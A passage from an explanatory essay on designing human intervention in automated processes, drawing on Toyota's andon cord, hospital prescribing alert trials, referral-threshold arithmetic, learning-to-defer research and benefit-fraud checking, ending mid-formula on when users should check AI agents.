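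Published counts of pulls differ widely. Gemba Academy, a training company, cites a virtual tour of Toyota's Kentucky plant that gave 5,000 pulls a day for 2,000 vehicles, or 2.5 per vehicle. *The triumph of lean production* (BBC News, 2007) reported only 2,000 pulls a week at the same plant. Neither source explains the difference, but the higher count fits Flinchbaugh's figures much better.

Instead of stopping the line, a team leader at Toyota can tag a car and send it for repair off the line, which makes sense if the repair would take hours. According to Flinchbaugh, traditional car plants handled most faults this way because of the pressure to keep the conveyor moving, but their repair areas had less control over quality than the stations on the line. Li and Blumenfeld (2005), in *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines*, modelled the choice at General Motors and found that stopping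 the line was better when repairs were short. The benefits office faces the same trade-off when it chooses between a hold and after-the-fact review.

### Where a process can safely pause

Stopping the conveyor at the fixed position gives the supervisor time to arrive and lets other workers finish their current tasks. If the conveyor stopped the moment someone pulled the cord, it would interrupt them halfway through. Lean Blog cites a Toyota handbook's warning that such interruptions can cause new errors.

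Pausing software partway through a task can also cause harm. Suppose a benefits system moves a claimant from one benefit to another by ending the old payment and then starting the new one. A reviewer who pauses the process between those steps leaves the claimant with neither payment. The system should accept a pause request at any time but pause only before the first step or after the second. If it pauses before the first, the old payment continues while the reviewer reads the case.

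A fallback state is the condition a process stays in while it waits for a person, such as continuing a payment. Designers need to choose it separately for each step. Stopping is safe for a car that is parking itself, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway has to reach the roadside first. For a claim, doing nothing can mean that the claimant keeps an existing payment or that they never receive a new one, and the second may do serious harm within days.

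A paused step can also block everything behind it. Toyota divides its assembly line into segments, with a small stock of cars between them. If one segment stops, the next can keep working on the cars in between. According to Liker and Meier, these buffers hold no more than about 10 minutes of work in total.

Flinchbaugh's model for a Chrysler factory shows how much the division matters. If each station has a chance *p* of stopping the line during one work cycle, the chance that at least one of *n* connected stations does so is

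1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each station stops the line once in 550 cycles, as in the Toyota estimate, a segment of 33 stations stops in about 6% of cycles. Six such segments joined into one line of 198 stations would stop in about 30%. Each worker who pulled the cord would then hold up six times as many colleagues, and managers would have a much stronger reason to discourage its use.

The buffers do not absorb every delay. The model predicts that even with room for 15 cars between two segments, the second would run out of work about 8% of the time, and Flinchbaugh did not design it for major breakdowns. Larger buffers also take up space, lengthen the time each car spends in the factory, and make problems harder to solve.

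Unlike cars on a conveyor, claims can be processed out of order, so holding one need delay only the decisions that depend on it. For example, a claimant's housing support might depend on the income figure under review. Before pausing the income decision, the reviewer should be able to see that link and choose whether to let the housing decision go ahead on the old figure.

### Authority that people can use

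*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. The person needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise the problem, control over their own conduct (not being exhausted, for instance), and the motivation to do the job properly. A cord or button provides only the means to intervene, and someone has to choose to use it, unlike a hard stop, which blocks the person doing the work whether or not they have doubts.

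Ford installed similar cords at a new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. BBC News reported that workers there pulled them twice a week and attributed this to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. The two plants may have counted pulls differently, and the number of pulls does not show how many faults workers caught. But differences in quality alone could hardly explain a gap of a thousandfold or more.

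Liker gave Lean Blog a more detailed account. Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years and created the role of team leader to answer the calls. Its finance department then told the plant that it would compare the results with those of a sister plant without team leaders, and might abolish the role if the results did not justify it. Ford later dropped the role. Liker believes the arrangement would have worked with more time, though he admits he cannot prove it.

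A worker who pulls the cord draws immediate attention to themselves, while the harm from letting a fault pass comes later and usually falls on someone else. So Lean Blog argues that the supervisor's reaction determines whether people keep using the cord, especially after a false alarm. Toyota's design makes it easier to react forgivingly, because a pull that the leader clears in time takes only a short visit. Where every signal causes a full stop, even a patient manager will find false alarms hard to welcome.

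Overseers of AI systems may face a similar imbalance. An operator who rejects a maintenance warning is easy to blame if the pump then fails, but an unnecessary repair may look like caution. Herrmann expects that many employees will reject an AI system's output only if their organisation protects or encourages that choice. Managers can provide some of this protection by stating in advance who may intervene and under what conditions, and by promising not to penalise anyone for a reasonable decision that turns out badly.

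Someone must also be free to answer. Flinchbaugh describes team leaders who each support about eight workers. At one pull per station for every 92 cars and a pace of 55 seconds per car, a leader would get a call roughly every ten minutes, too often to work at a station full-time. Yet in 2019 a logistics employee at a Hino truck plant in West Virginia wrote that team leaders there were normally covering stations and could not step in to help. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message* (2026) quotes the comment from a website of anonymous reviews and cautions that such reviews cannot establish how a plant operates. The comment is weak evidence about Hino, but any understaffed organisation could have the problem it describes.

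Graban has also seen a hospital introduce a "stop the line" procedure for patient safety that sent alerts to an email inbox or a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. The European Data Protection Supervisor uses the same factory phrase in its guidance on automated decisions. Any organisation that adopts it should be able to say who will respond and how quickly.

### Turning interventions into repairs

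If people have to make the same correction repeatedly, someone should repair the process. Toyota UK's *Andon* says the company analyses the frequency and type of problems. Flinchbaugh describes ranking the causes of cord pulls so that staff can focus on the most persistent ones. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) says the team leader should investigate the causes of earlier calls when no lamp is lit.

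Herrmann calls a lasting change to an AI system "reconfiguration" and treats frequent, similar interventions as a reason to make one. If truck drivers suspend the brake assistant at every motorway junction, engineers could use map data to suppress it there automatically and clearly warn the driver instead. If a fraud detector wrongly flags nearly every claimant with dual citizenship, reviewers can clear them one at a time, but the detector will keep flagging others until someone changes it.

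To make such patterns visible, the system has to record each intervention and its effects, preferably with the person's reason for stepping in. Herrmann would let the software propose a change or learn from the recorded cases, but thinks a human expert should normally approve the result before it takes effect. A correction may reflect a special circumstance, and a system that learned from it automatically could turn the exception into a general rule.

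Successful interventions can go unrecorded because nothing bad happens. *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, an interview study from Romania, describes staff who stopped work when a label did not match a chart or a wristband did not match a patient. Laboratory staff withdrew samples before analysis because the labels disagreed with the collection register. The staff accepted the delay to be certain, but the errors they prevented never entered the incident system, so nobody could tell from it how often labels were wrong.

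A record of interventions can also discourage people from intervening. Against the Current (1989), a US socialist magazine, described how managers could speed up an assembly line until the andon lights showed its weakest points, fix those, and then increase the pressure again. The same article quotes a manager at NUMMI, a California plant run jointly by Toyota and General Motors, assuring workers that "It's OK to shut the line down". Both accounts may be accurate. Workers who expect each repair to bring a faster line have a reason not to pull the cord, even if nobody would reprimand them for pulling it.

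## Hard stops and soft warnings in hospital prescribing

Designers can build a check into the work itself rather than rely on a worker to pull a cord. The check can be a soft warning, which the person doing the work can dismiss, or a hard stop, which blocks them until they get outside permission or change their plan. Hospitals have tested both in randomised trials.

In these trials, software checks doctors' drug orders and can show an alert or refuse an order. The trials are therefore evidence about how people respond when a check interrupts or blocks them, and about what can go wrong when an urgent action has to wait, but not about whether people or software have better judgement.

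The ordering system checks each new order against the patient's record for problems such as an allergy or a dangerous drug combination. Between 6% and 8% of orders produce an alert, according to a Yale review of 32 articles summarised in TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*.

### The warfarin trial

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that this was one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". In August 2006 his team began a trial with 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals. For one randomly chosen group, a pop-up window blocked any order that would combine the two drugs. For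 the other group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber as usual.

According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, a clinician could get past the block by stating in the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection, or by bypassing the ordering system and phoning the pharmacist. Penn Medicine calls the design a "nearly hard stop" because both routes were available but deliberately inconvenient.

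The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group facing the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the comparison group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of an undesired response were about an eighth as high with the block. The 95% confidence interval for this odds ratio was 0.045 to 0.33, and even a ratio of 0.33 would be a large effect.

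The trial was due to run for seven months, but the university's ethics board ended it after six. Four patients in the blocked group had waited up to three days for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine states that none of the four came to harm, but Strom told the Wall Street Journal that the block "actually hurt people", a remark quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*. He may have been counting the delay itself as a harm.

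In an editorial published with the trial, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston found the delays to the antibiotic especially worrying. The antibiotic is the best single drug for some serious infections, and he judged that going without it endangered these patients more than the risk of bleeding did.

If clinicians facing the block had behaved like the comparison group, they would have given the desired response to about 26 of their 194 alerts. They gave it to 111, so the block prevented about 85 prompt reorders. It also delayed treatment for four patients, or one for about every 21 reorders prevented. On these rough figures, the block did more good than harm only if the average delay was less than 21 times as harmful as the average reorder it prevented. The main result counts orders rather than episodes of bleeding, so it cannot show whether this was true.

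The ten-minute measure also favours the block. If a clinician got distracted and forgot to reorder an essential drug within ten minutes, that delay would have counted as a desired response. In the comparison group, a pharmacist's call that changed the prescriber's mind after half an hour would have come too late to count.

The ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block was so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the comparison group might be unethical. It let the trial go ahead on condition that the researchers monitor patients for harm, and this monitoring revealed the delays. A hospital that had installed the block without monitoring for harm, and had counted only dangerous drug combinations, would have recorded it as a success.

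### Why treatment stopped, and what a bypass needs

Strom attributed the delays to prescribers getting distracted partway through an order and never phoning the pharmacist. The design made this easy because the Philadelphia block stopped the order without alerting the pharmacist, who could help only if the prescriber remembered to phone. By contrast, when a Toyota worker pulls the andon cord, the same signal that may stop the line also alerts the team leader.

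The exemption was also too narrow. It covered patients who needed the antibiotic to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, but a doctor treating an active infection, where hours may matter, had to use the phone. The problem for warfarin patients was that they went without the drug by default if nobody responded, even though nobody had decided that they should stop taking it. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) quote a description of these cases as "inadvertent warfarin discontinuation" in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies.

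An urgent bypass would have needed at least three things that the block lacked. One is a way to reach the pharmacist without a phone call. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use*, the protocol for a later trial involving newer anticoagulants, describes an alert with a button for asking a pharmacist to review the case. Once the prescriber clicks it, the request has been made, even if the prescriber is then called away.

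The pharmacist may be busy too, so a prescriber who declares the case urgent should be able to start treatment at once and have the pharmacist review it soon afterwards. This makes sense if a single dose adds little risk and the pharmacist can step in before the next one. Finally, any blocked order should stay on a list of unresolved cases, and the system should alert a second person if nobody has settled it within a set time, so that an unanswered request leads to a phone call and the patient doesn't go without the drug.

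Prescribers may start using a bypass for every blocked order. At the Philadelphia hospitals, about 300 patients a year were receiving both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Managers therefore need to check how often prescribers declare a case urgent and whether those declarations are justified. If nearly every blocked order goes through as urgent, the hard stop is working like a soft warning that takes more steps to override.

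The same inconvenient phone call can be acceptable when less depends on the blocked order. Horng, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians*, cite a study in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned to override only 3% of the alerts, and the hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, not counting the doctors' time. Some doctors may have given up on a test they had reason to repeat. But the earlier result is usually available, so losing a duplicate blood test matters less than losing an antibiotic order, which leaves the patient without treatment.

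Strom recommended using hard stops very sparingly, where there is no alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Such a prescription is almost never right, so blocking it rarely delays treatment that a patient needs.

People who find a hard stop unreasonable may also look for ways around it. Three of the ten studies of user experience in the Yale review found poor acceptance. In one, doctors had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note, so they avoided the note template, and the documentation did not improve. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold for the block. False data is worse than an honest override because it misleads anyone who later relies on the record.

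### Asking for an answer, adding information, or changing the screen

If blocking is too risky, a designer might make a soft warning harder to ignore. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested this with 1,963 clinicians between August 2006 and December 2007. The alert concerned warfarin combined with NSAIDs, a family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. One group had to respond to a custom-made alert, while the other saw the commercial system's alert, which needed no response.

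Requiring a response evidently did little to make clinicians reconsider. They gave up the order after 25% of the alerts that required a response (114 of 464) and 28% of the passive ones (154 of 560). The adjusted odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high with the required response (confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). This range is consistent with a modest benefit or a considerable worsening, but not with a benefit close to that of the block. The two trials involved different drugs and different comparison groups, so the gap between 57% and 25% does not isolate the effect of a firmer alert.

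A more appealing idea is to give the doctor better information. Duke, Li and Dexter tested this in a six-month randomised trial with 1,029 outpatient doctors, using alerts about drug combinations that can raise blood potassium to dangerous levels. One group's alerts included the patient's latest potassium result and a measure of kidney function, while the other group saw the ordinary alert. If the added results had helped, doctors who saw them should have followed the alerts more often for patients whose results already showed a high risk.

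For high-risk patients, doctors followed 15.3% of the enriched alerts and 16.8% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For patients at normal risk, they followed 14.6% of the enriched alerts and 18.6% of the ordinary ones. That drop may have been reasonable, since a normal result is some reason to continue despite an alert. But doctors who could see the results still followed alerts at nearly the same rate for both groups of patients. In signal detection terms, the extra information seems to have made doctors more willing to dismiss alerts without making them better at identifying the dangerous cases.

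In *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients*, the pharmacy professors Horn and Hansten conclude that potentially fatal interactions need a more forceful alert, and that pharmacists may sometimes have to take the initiative. Given what happened in Philadelphia, involving a pharmacist seems safer than making the alert more forceful.

In the emergency department of a Boston hospital, Horng and colleagues changed the ordering screen to put a red highlight around the checkbox of any test or drug that someone had already ordered during the same visit. Clinicians saw the highlight while choosing what to order and did not have to dismiss anything. The study compared the year before each change with the year after and covered 184,694 patients.

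Unintentional duplicate orders fell by 49% for laboratory tests and 40% for X-rays and other scans, after adjustment for how busy the department was and other factors. The unadjusted counts fell less, from 4,485 to 2,731 for laboratory tests and from 956 to 782 for scans. Duplicate drug orders did not change significantly, but they were already rare.

The study was not randomised and did not compare the highlight with an interruptive alert, so it cannot show which works better. It also counted an order as an unintentional duplicate only if someone later cancelled one of the pair, so it missed duplicates that nobody noticed. The result is still encouraging for mistakes that people make because they lack a fact, since a doctor who does not know that a colleague has already ordered a blood test has no reason to resist the reminder. A coloured box may not be enough to change the mind of a doctor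 who has already decided to combine two drugs.

The Yale review found only four studies that directly compared hard stops with soft stops. Hard stops did better in three, and the fourth, on renewing orders for physical restraints, found no difference. None compared rates of adverse events, the comparison a hospital would most want after the warfarin trial.

### When an override is right

Clinicians override most alerts. Poly and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. These rates do not establish that doctors are careless or that the alerts are useless, though people often cite them as proof of one or the other.

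Two wards could each receive 100 alerts and override 90 of them, giving both an override rate of 90%, but have different problems. If only ten alerts on the first ward called for a change and the doctors made all ten changes, the problem there is needless interruptions. If 40 alerts on the second ward called for a change and the doctors made ten of those changes and missed 30, that ward is letting dangerous orders through.

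Someone has to examine the overridden cases to distinguish appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones. Researchers who did this judged very different shares of overrides to be appropriate, even for alerts of the same type.

| Subject of the alert | Overrides judged appropriate, range across studies |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |
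| Risks for older patients | 14.3–57% |

*The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* cites earlier research in which inappropriate overrides made harm to patients about six times as likely.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,243 alerts from a trial in 15 US primary care clinics. The alerts recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The paper calls the alert a hard stop because doctors had to respond to it, but they could dismiss it by choosing a reason or postpone it to the next visit, so it was a soft warning in the sense used here. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and postponed another 14.6%, which the override rate leaves out.

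Many had sound reasons. The most common was that they would measure the blood pressure again, and some noted that the patient had had a severe allergic reaction to the recommended type of drug. Others objected to the timing, because the alert appeared as soon as they opened the patient's chart. One wrote, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT", where BPA is the software's abbreviation for such an alert.

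Yet doctors who saw the alerts took a recommended action in 49.9% of cases, against 34.6% among doctors who did not see them, and their patients' blood pressure improved more. Many seem to have dismissed the alert, talked to the patient and then ordered the treatment in the ordinary way. The alerts came with orders already ticked, and in four cases a doctor who accepted an alert appears to have signed an order by mistake. One patient found a drug on their medication list that they had never taken.

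High override rates also do not prove that people have stopped paying attention. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, point out that tired doctors would probably dismiss all types of alert at similar rates. In one outpatient study they discuss, alerts about drug interactions had the highest share of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. The doctors may have been underestimating the danger of interactions, in which case stating its severity more clearly would help more than reducing alerts in general.

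Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the share of appropriate responses, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure, but it would suit other settings, including approval requests from AI agents.

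### Fewer and quieter alerts

The best recent evidence for showing fewer alerts comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units, published in The Lancet in January 2024. The units switched at different times to a system that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk for intensive care patients. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that patients then received 12% fewer high-risk combinations. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) adds that staff monitored patients better when such a combination was unavoidable, and that stays in intensive care became shorter.

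Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. The new system presumably added alerts in the other four, so the 12% does not measure the effect of filtering alone. It still shows that a short list of well-chosen warnings can change what patients receive without blocking anyone.

Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which found that alerts improved prescribing. Improvement was less common in randomised trials (8 of 13) than in studies with other designs (50 of 56), most of which had not allowed for seasonal changes. All four studies of purely passive alerts reported a benefit, but none was randomised. The Philadelphia block is counted among the 58 successes because it did change prescribing. Only 11 of the 69 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found an improvement.

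Horng and colleagues suggest that passive cues could also display the predictions of machine-learning models. They expect this design to tolerate imperfect predictions because a clinician would still make the decision. This is plausible for false alarms, since an unnecessary highlight takes only a moment to dismiss. A missing highlight is more dangerous if doctors come to treat unmarked orders as safe. Ray and colleagues raise a similar concern that making alerts more selective can leave out some that a patient needed. Because a warning that never appeared leaves no override record to examine later, a hospital that filters its alerts also has to check a sample of the orders that passed without one.

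## Choosing which decisions go to a person, and when to ask

A hospital that filters its alerts, or an office that flags doubtful claims, has to choose which decisions to refer to a person and which to leave to the system. Every referral takes up a reviewer's time and may make someone wait, and the burden depends partly on when the request arrives.

### The referral threshold

A referral is worthwhile if the harm a reviewer is likely to prevent exceeds the cost of the check and the delay. As before, *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *s* the share of errors that reviewers correct, *H* the harm from an error and *d* the cost of the delay. If *c* is the cost of the check, the system should refer a decision when

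*p* × *s* × *H* > *c* + *d*

Dividing both sides by *sH* gives a threshold for the chance of error:

*p* > (*c* + *d*) ÷ (*s* × *H*)

In the invented benefits office, *sH* is 80% of 500 units, or 400. A check counts as 5 units and a day's wait as 10, so the threshold is 15 ÷ 400, or 3.75%. The average decision has a 2% chance of being wrong, which is below the threshold, while the average flagged decision, at about 25%, is far above it.

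The threshold moves a long way when the circumstances change.

| Circumstances in the invented office | Referral threshold |
|---|---|
| As described | 15 ÷ 400 = 3.75% |
| The check delays nobody, because payments go out in the evening | 5 ÷ 400 = 1.25% |
| A day's delay does 50 units of harm | 55 ÷ 400 = 13.75% |
| Reviewers correct only half the errors they see | 15 ÷ 250 = 6% |
| A wrong decision does 5,000 units of harm | 15 ÷ 4,000 = 0.375% |

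In the last row, errors do so much harm that even the average unflagged decision, with about a 0.43% chance of being wrong, would be worth checking. Flags then no longer save the office any work.

The rule applies to each additional case, because a good average can hide some that aren't worth checking. Suppose the office makes its software more cautious, so that it flags another 35 cases a day, one of which is wrong. The 100 flagged cases would then contain 17 errors, a rate that still looks well worth checking. However, checking the extra 35 cases would add 525 units of work and delay but avert only 400 units of harm.

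The rule also assumes that reviewers never wrongly change a sound decision. If they wrongly changed one sound decision in every hundred they saw, and each change caused 500 units of harm, the threshold would rise to about 4.9%.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) used the same kind of comparison to decide when software should offer help. When a user opened an email in Microsoft Outlook, his program LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange a meeting. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

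Suppose first that asking is not an option. Acting brings a gain *G* if the user wanted the appointment and a loss *L* if they did not, both compared with doing nothing. If *g* is the probability that they wanted it, acting is better when *g* × *G* is greater than (1 − *g*) × *L*, which means when

*g* > *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

Besides acting or doing nothing, the program can ask. A needless question usually annoys people less than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action is worth less than simply taking it. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the person wants the action is in the middle of the range. As an example with invented values on a scale from 0 to 1, suppose the right choice without a question is worth 1, an unwanted action 0, a missed opportunity to help 0.2, and a question 0.8 whether or not the person wants the action. The program should then do nothing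 when the probability is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 80%, and act when it is above 80%.

These thresholds depend on the user's situation. Horvitz notes that the threshold for acting rises when the user is absorbed in another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if help doesn't come.

Automated systems under human oversight can make a similar three-way choice. A benefits system, for example, can settle a claim that is almost certainly sound, refer a doubtful one to a reviewer, or ask the claimant for a missing payslip without using the reviewer's time.

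LookOut also let users set the thresholds directly, without assigning values to the outcomes, but a threshold still implies values. If a manager at the invented office refers only cases with at least a 20% chance of error, the manager is counting a check and a day's wait as a loss of 80 units instead of 15. Calculating the implied value can show whether the manager intended it.

### Learning to defer

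Referral rules need an estimate of the chance of error. Researchers in learning to defer, a field of machine learning, try to derive both the estimate and the rule from data. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) reports that the methods in the field's founding papers, from 2018 and 2020, trained a predictor and its referral rule together. Later methods take an existing model and learn only when to pass its cases to a person.

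The rule has to take into account the person's ability as well as the machine's. If a claim is hard to judge because the employer's records no longer exist, the reviewer may do no better than the software. In the terms used above, *s* varies from case to case, and even a very doubtful decision may not be worth referring if *s* is close to zero.

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out that most of this research pairs one model with one human and learns from past cases with known answers. Its method instead learns while the work is going on, and limits how many cases each person or model can take over the long run. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) allows for a reviewer whose accuracy changes with workload. It sets upper and lower limits on that workload, and if the system refers too few cases, a growing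 penalty pushes it to refer more.

Saketos and colleagues include the queue in the referral rule itself. A language model answers each query and gives a confidence level, and the system either accepts the answer or sends the query to an expert. It should refer the query when

*E* × (1 − *h*) > *M*(*b*)

Here *E* is the cost of a wrong answer, *h* is the model's accuracy at that confidence level, and *b* is the number of queries already waiting. *M*(*b*) is the cost of the review plus the expected cost of making the queue longer, including the extra wait for later queries. This is the same rule as the benefits office's, except that the experts are always right and the delay depends on the backlog. If a backlog doubled the office's wait to two days, the threshold would rise from 3.75% to 25 ÷ 400, or 6.25%.

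In tests on mathematical and medical questions, allowing for the queue made no difference when the experts could finish each query before the next one arrived, but it improved results considerably when they were slower.

A system that learns on the job finds out whether its answer was right only if it refers the query to a person. If it is right 80% of the time at some confidence level, there is about a one-in-three chance that its first five reviewed answers at that level are all correct. A system that took this record at face value would stop referring such answers and never see the errors that could correct its estimate.

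Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem by deliberately underestimating accuracy. Their system starts by assuming zero accuracy at every level, then uses the lowest accuracy that reasonably fits the reviews completed so far. It therefore refers more cases at the beginning and fewer as the evidence builds up. This takes more of reviewers' time early on, when an organisation may be most eager to show that automation saves time.

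### When the confidence score is wrong

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of errors, so about one in ten of the decisions that the software scores as 10% likely to be wrong should be wrong. An office that has time for 65 checks needs only a good ranking, since it will check the 65 most doubtful cases whatever their scores. If it instead checks every case whose score passes a threshold, it also needs calibrated scores.

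Suppose 100 claims of a new type reach the invented office each day. The software gives each a 1% chance of being wrong, but the true chance is 8%. Based on the software's estimate, checking a claim would avert 4 units of harm and cost 15, so the office lets the claims through unchecked. Each check would actually avert 32 units, so the office loses a net 1,700 units a day by not checking.

There are several ways to estimate a language model's confidence. One common method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how many answers agree. Agreement often goes with accuracy, but a model can repeat the same mistake, so Saketos and colleagues treat the link as something to measure.

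Even a useful signal can miss many errors. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) tested a system that makes predictions from clinical notes in several languages. Without referrals, 71.5% of its predictions were right and about 1,425 were wrong. A verification step then accepted 72.3% of the cases and sent the rest for review. The referred cases contained about 861 of the errors, but the accepted cases still contained about 564.

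The selection was much better than chance, since about 62% of the referred predictions were wrong, but nearly 16% of the accepted ones were wrong too. If reviewers corrected 70% of the errors they saw, a rate the paper uses only as an illustration, about 603 of the 1,425 errors would disappear and more than 800 would remain. The rise in accuracy on the accepted cases, from 71.5% to 84.4%, could easily reassure a hospital more than it should.

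### Errors that leave no trace

Some errors leave no sign for a flag to detect. US states face this problem with the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states that pay the wrong amount too often will have to cover part of the cost of benefits, so many want to check cases before paying. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated two ways of choosing which cases to check.

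A risk score uses past cases to estimate how likely a household's payment is to be wrong, but the reviewer still has to find the mistake. An AI flag points to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. The simulation assumes that a reviewer needs 10 minutes to search one part of a case and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. It also assumes that following up a flag takes 5 minutes and that the reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors.

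In the referral rule, flags lower *c* and raise *s*. Leaving delay aside, those two assumptions reduce the threshold by more than two-thirds, which helps explain why risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as flags and scores combined. Chohlas-Wood finds an advantage under a wide range of assumptions but notes that AI's ability to find SNAP errors is largely unproven. States would need to measure these rates before relying on the result.

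The flags cannot reveal income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file refers to it. A risk score might still pick out the household if similar households have often left out income. The combined design in the simulation therefore has reviewers check all the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the riskiest unflagged cases. This design still misses undisclosed jobs in flagged cases, because reviewers correct the flagged problem, such as a wrong payslip, and search no further.

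Only a random sample can show how many errors the selection misses, and the federal government already requires one for SNAP. Each month, state auditors draw households at random, re-examine their files, interview them again and collect new information. The interviews matter as much as the randomness, because rereading the same documents would not reveal a job that the household never disclosed. Developers also use the audit records to build the risk scores.

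Checking a random sample of unflagged decisions adds little cost, though it looks wasteful under the referral rule. The invented office lets 935 unflagged decisions through each day, and 4 of them are wrong. If reviewers check 20 of the 935 at random after the letters have gone out, the checks cost 100 units a day and avert at most 34 units of harm. The net cost of 66 units is about 1% of what the office gains from holding its flagged cases.

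In return, the sample lets the office notice when its flags stop working. Suppose a new claim form triples the number of unflagged errors to 12 a day. The extra errors would do 4,000 units of harm a day, but the number of flags might not change. In a month of 21 working days, the sample would turn up four or five errors instead of the usual one or two, a small enough increase that staff might need another month to be sure. With a sample of 100 a day, the monthly count would rise from about 7 to about 22, but sampling that many would do 500 units of harm a day.

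Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) mixes random cases with those a model flags for human review. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance on their first payment. A machine-learning model refers the requests it rates as high-risk to an employee, who decides whether to pay. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), employees also receive a randomly selected control group. DWP doesn't show them a risk rating or tell them whether the model referred a case, so they cannot simply assume that a referral means fraud.

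The department compares the model with the control group, which is selected at random. In 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. When an employee approved a flagged request, the median payment came one day later than for requests approved automatically.

A ratio like this cannot show that the referrals are worthwhile. If 1% of random requests were fraudulent, three times that rate would be 3%, below the invented office's threshold of 3.75%, but if 2% were, it would be 6%, above the threshold. The actual savings seem modest. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* quotes a letter in which the department's top official said that employees had rejected around 7,000 flagged requests, which directly saved less than £5 million over three years. The department paid £800 million in advances in 2024–25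 alone.

The benchmark also has to hold for different groups of claimants. The department found that the model flagged some age groups more often than people aged 35 to 44, although those flags were correct less often. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but employees rejected flagged requests from the two groups at similar rates. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* describes claimants aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals as over-referred, and says both groups were more likely to have to find extra evidence.

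The result for older claimants is the clearer fault under the referral rule, because flagging them is more likely to cause a needless interruption. The equal rejection rates for UK and non-UK nationals are more reassuring, but only if the employees judged both groups equally well. DWP plans to retrain the model. DWP could not test for differences by race or disability because too few flagged claimants had answered its equality questions.

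### When to check a long task

A benefits decision is a single event, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps, and a mistake at step 3 can spoil everything after it. Checking every step is tedious, but checking only the result can mean redoing most of the work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for the checking schedule that takes the least time overall.

They began by watching eight people use existing agents for tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. When something went wrong, people usually compared the result with what they wanted, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it repeated the work from there. The paper calls this pattern confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

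The model puts a time on each part. Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step *i* is right and will next check after step *j*. The expected time from then on is

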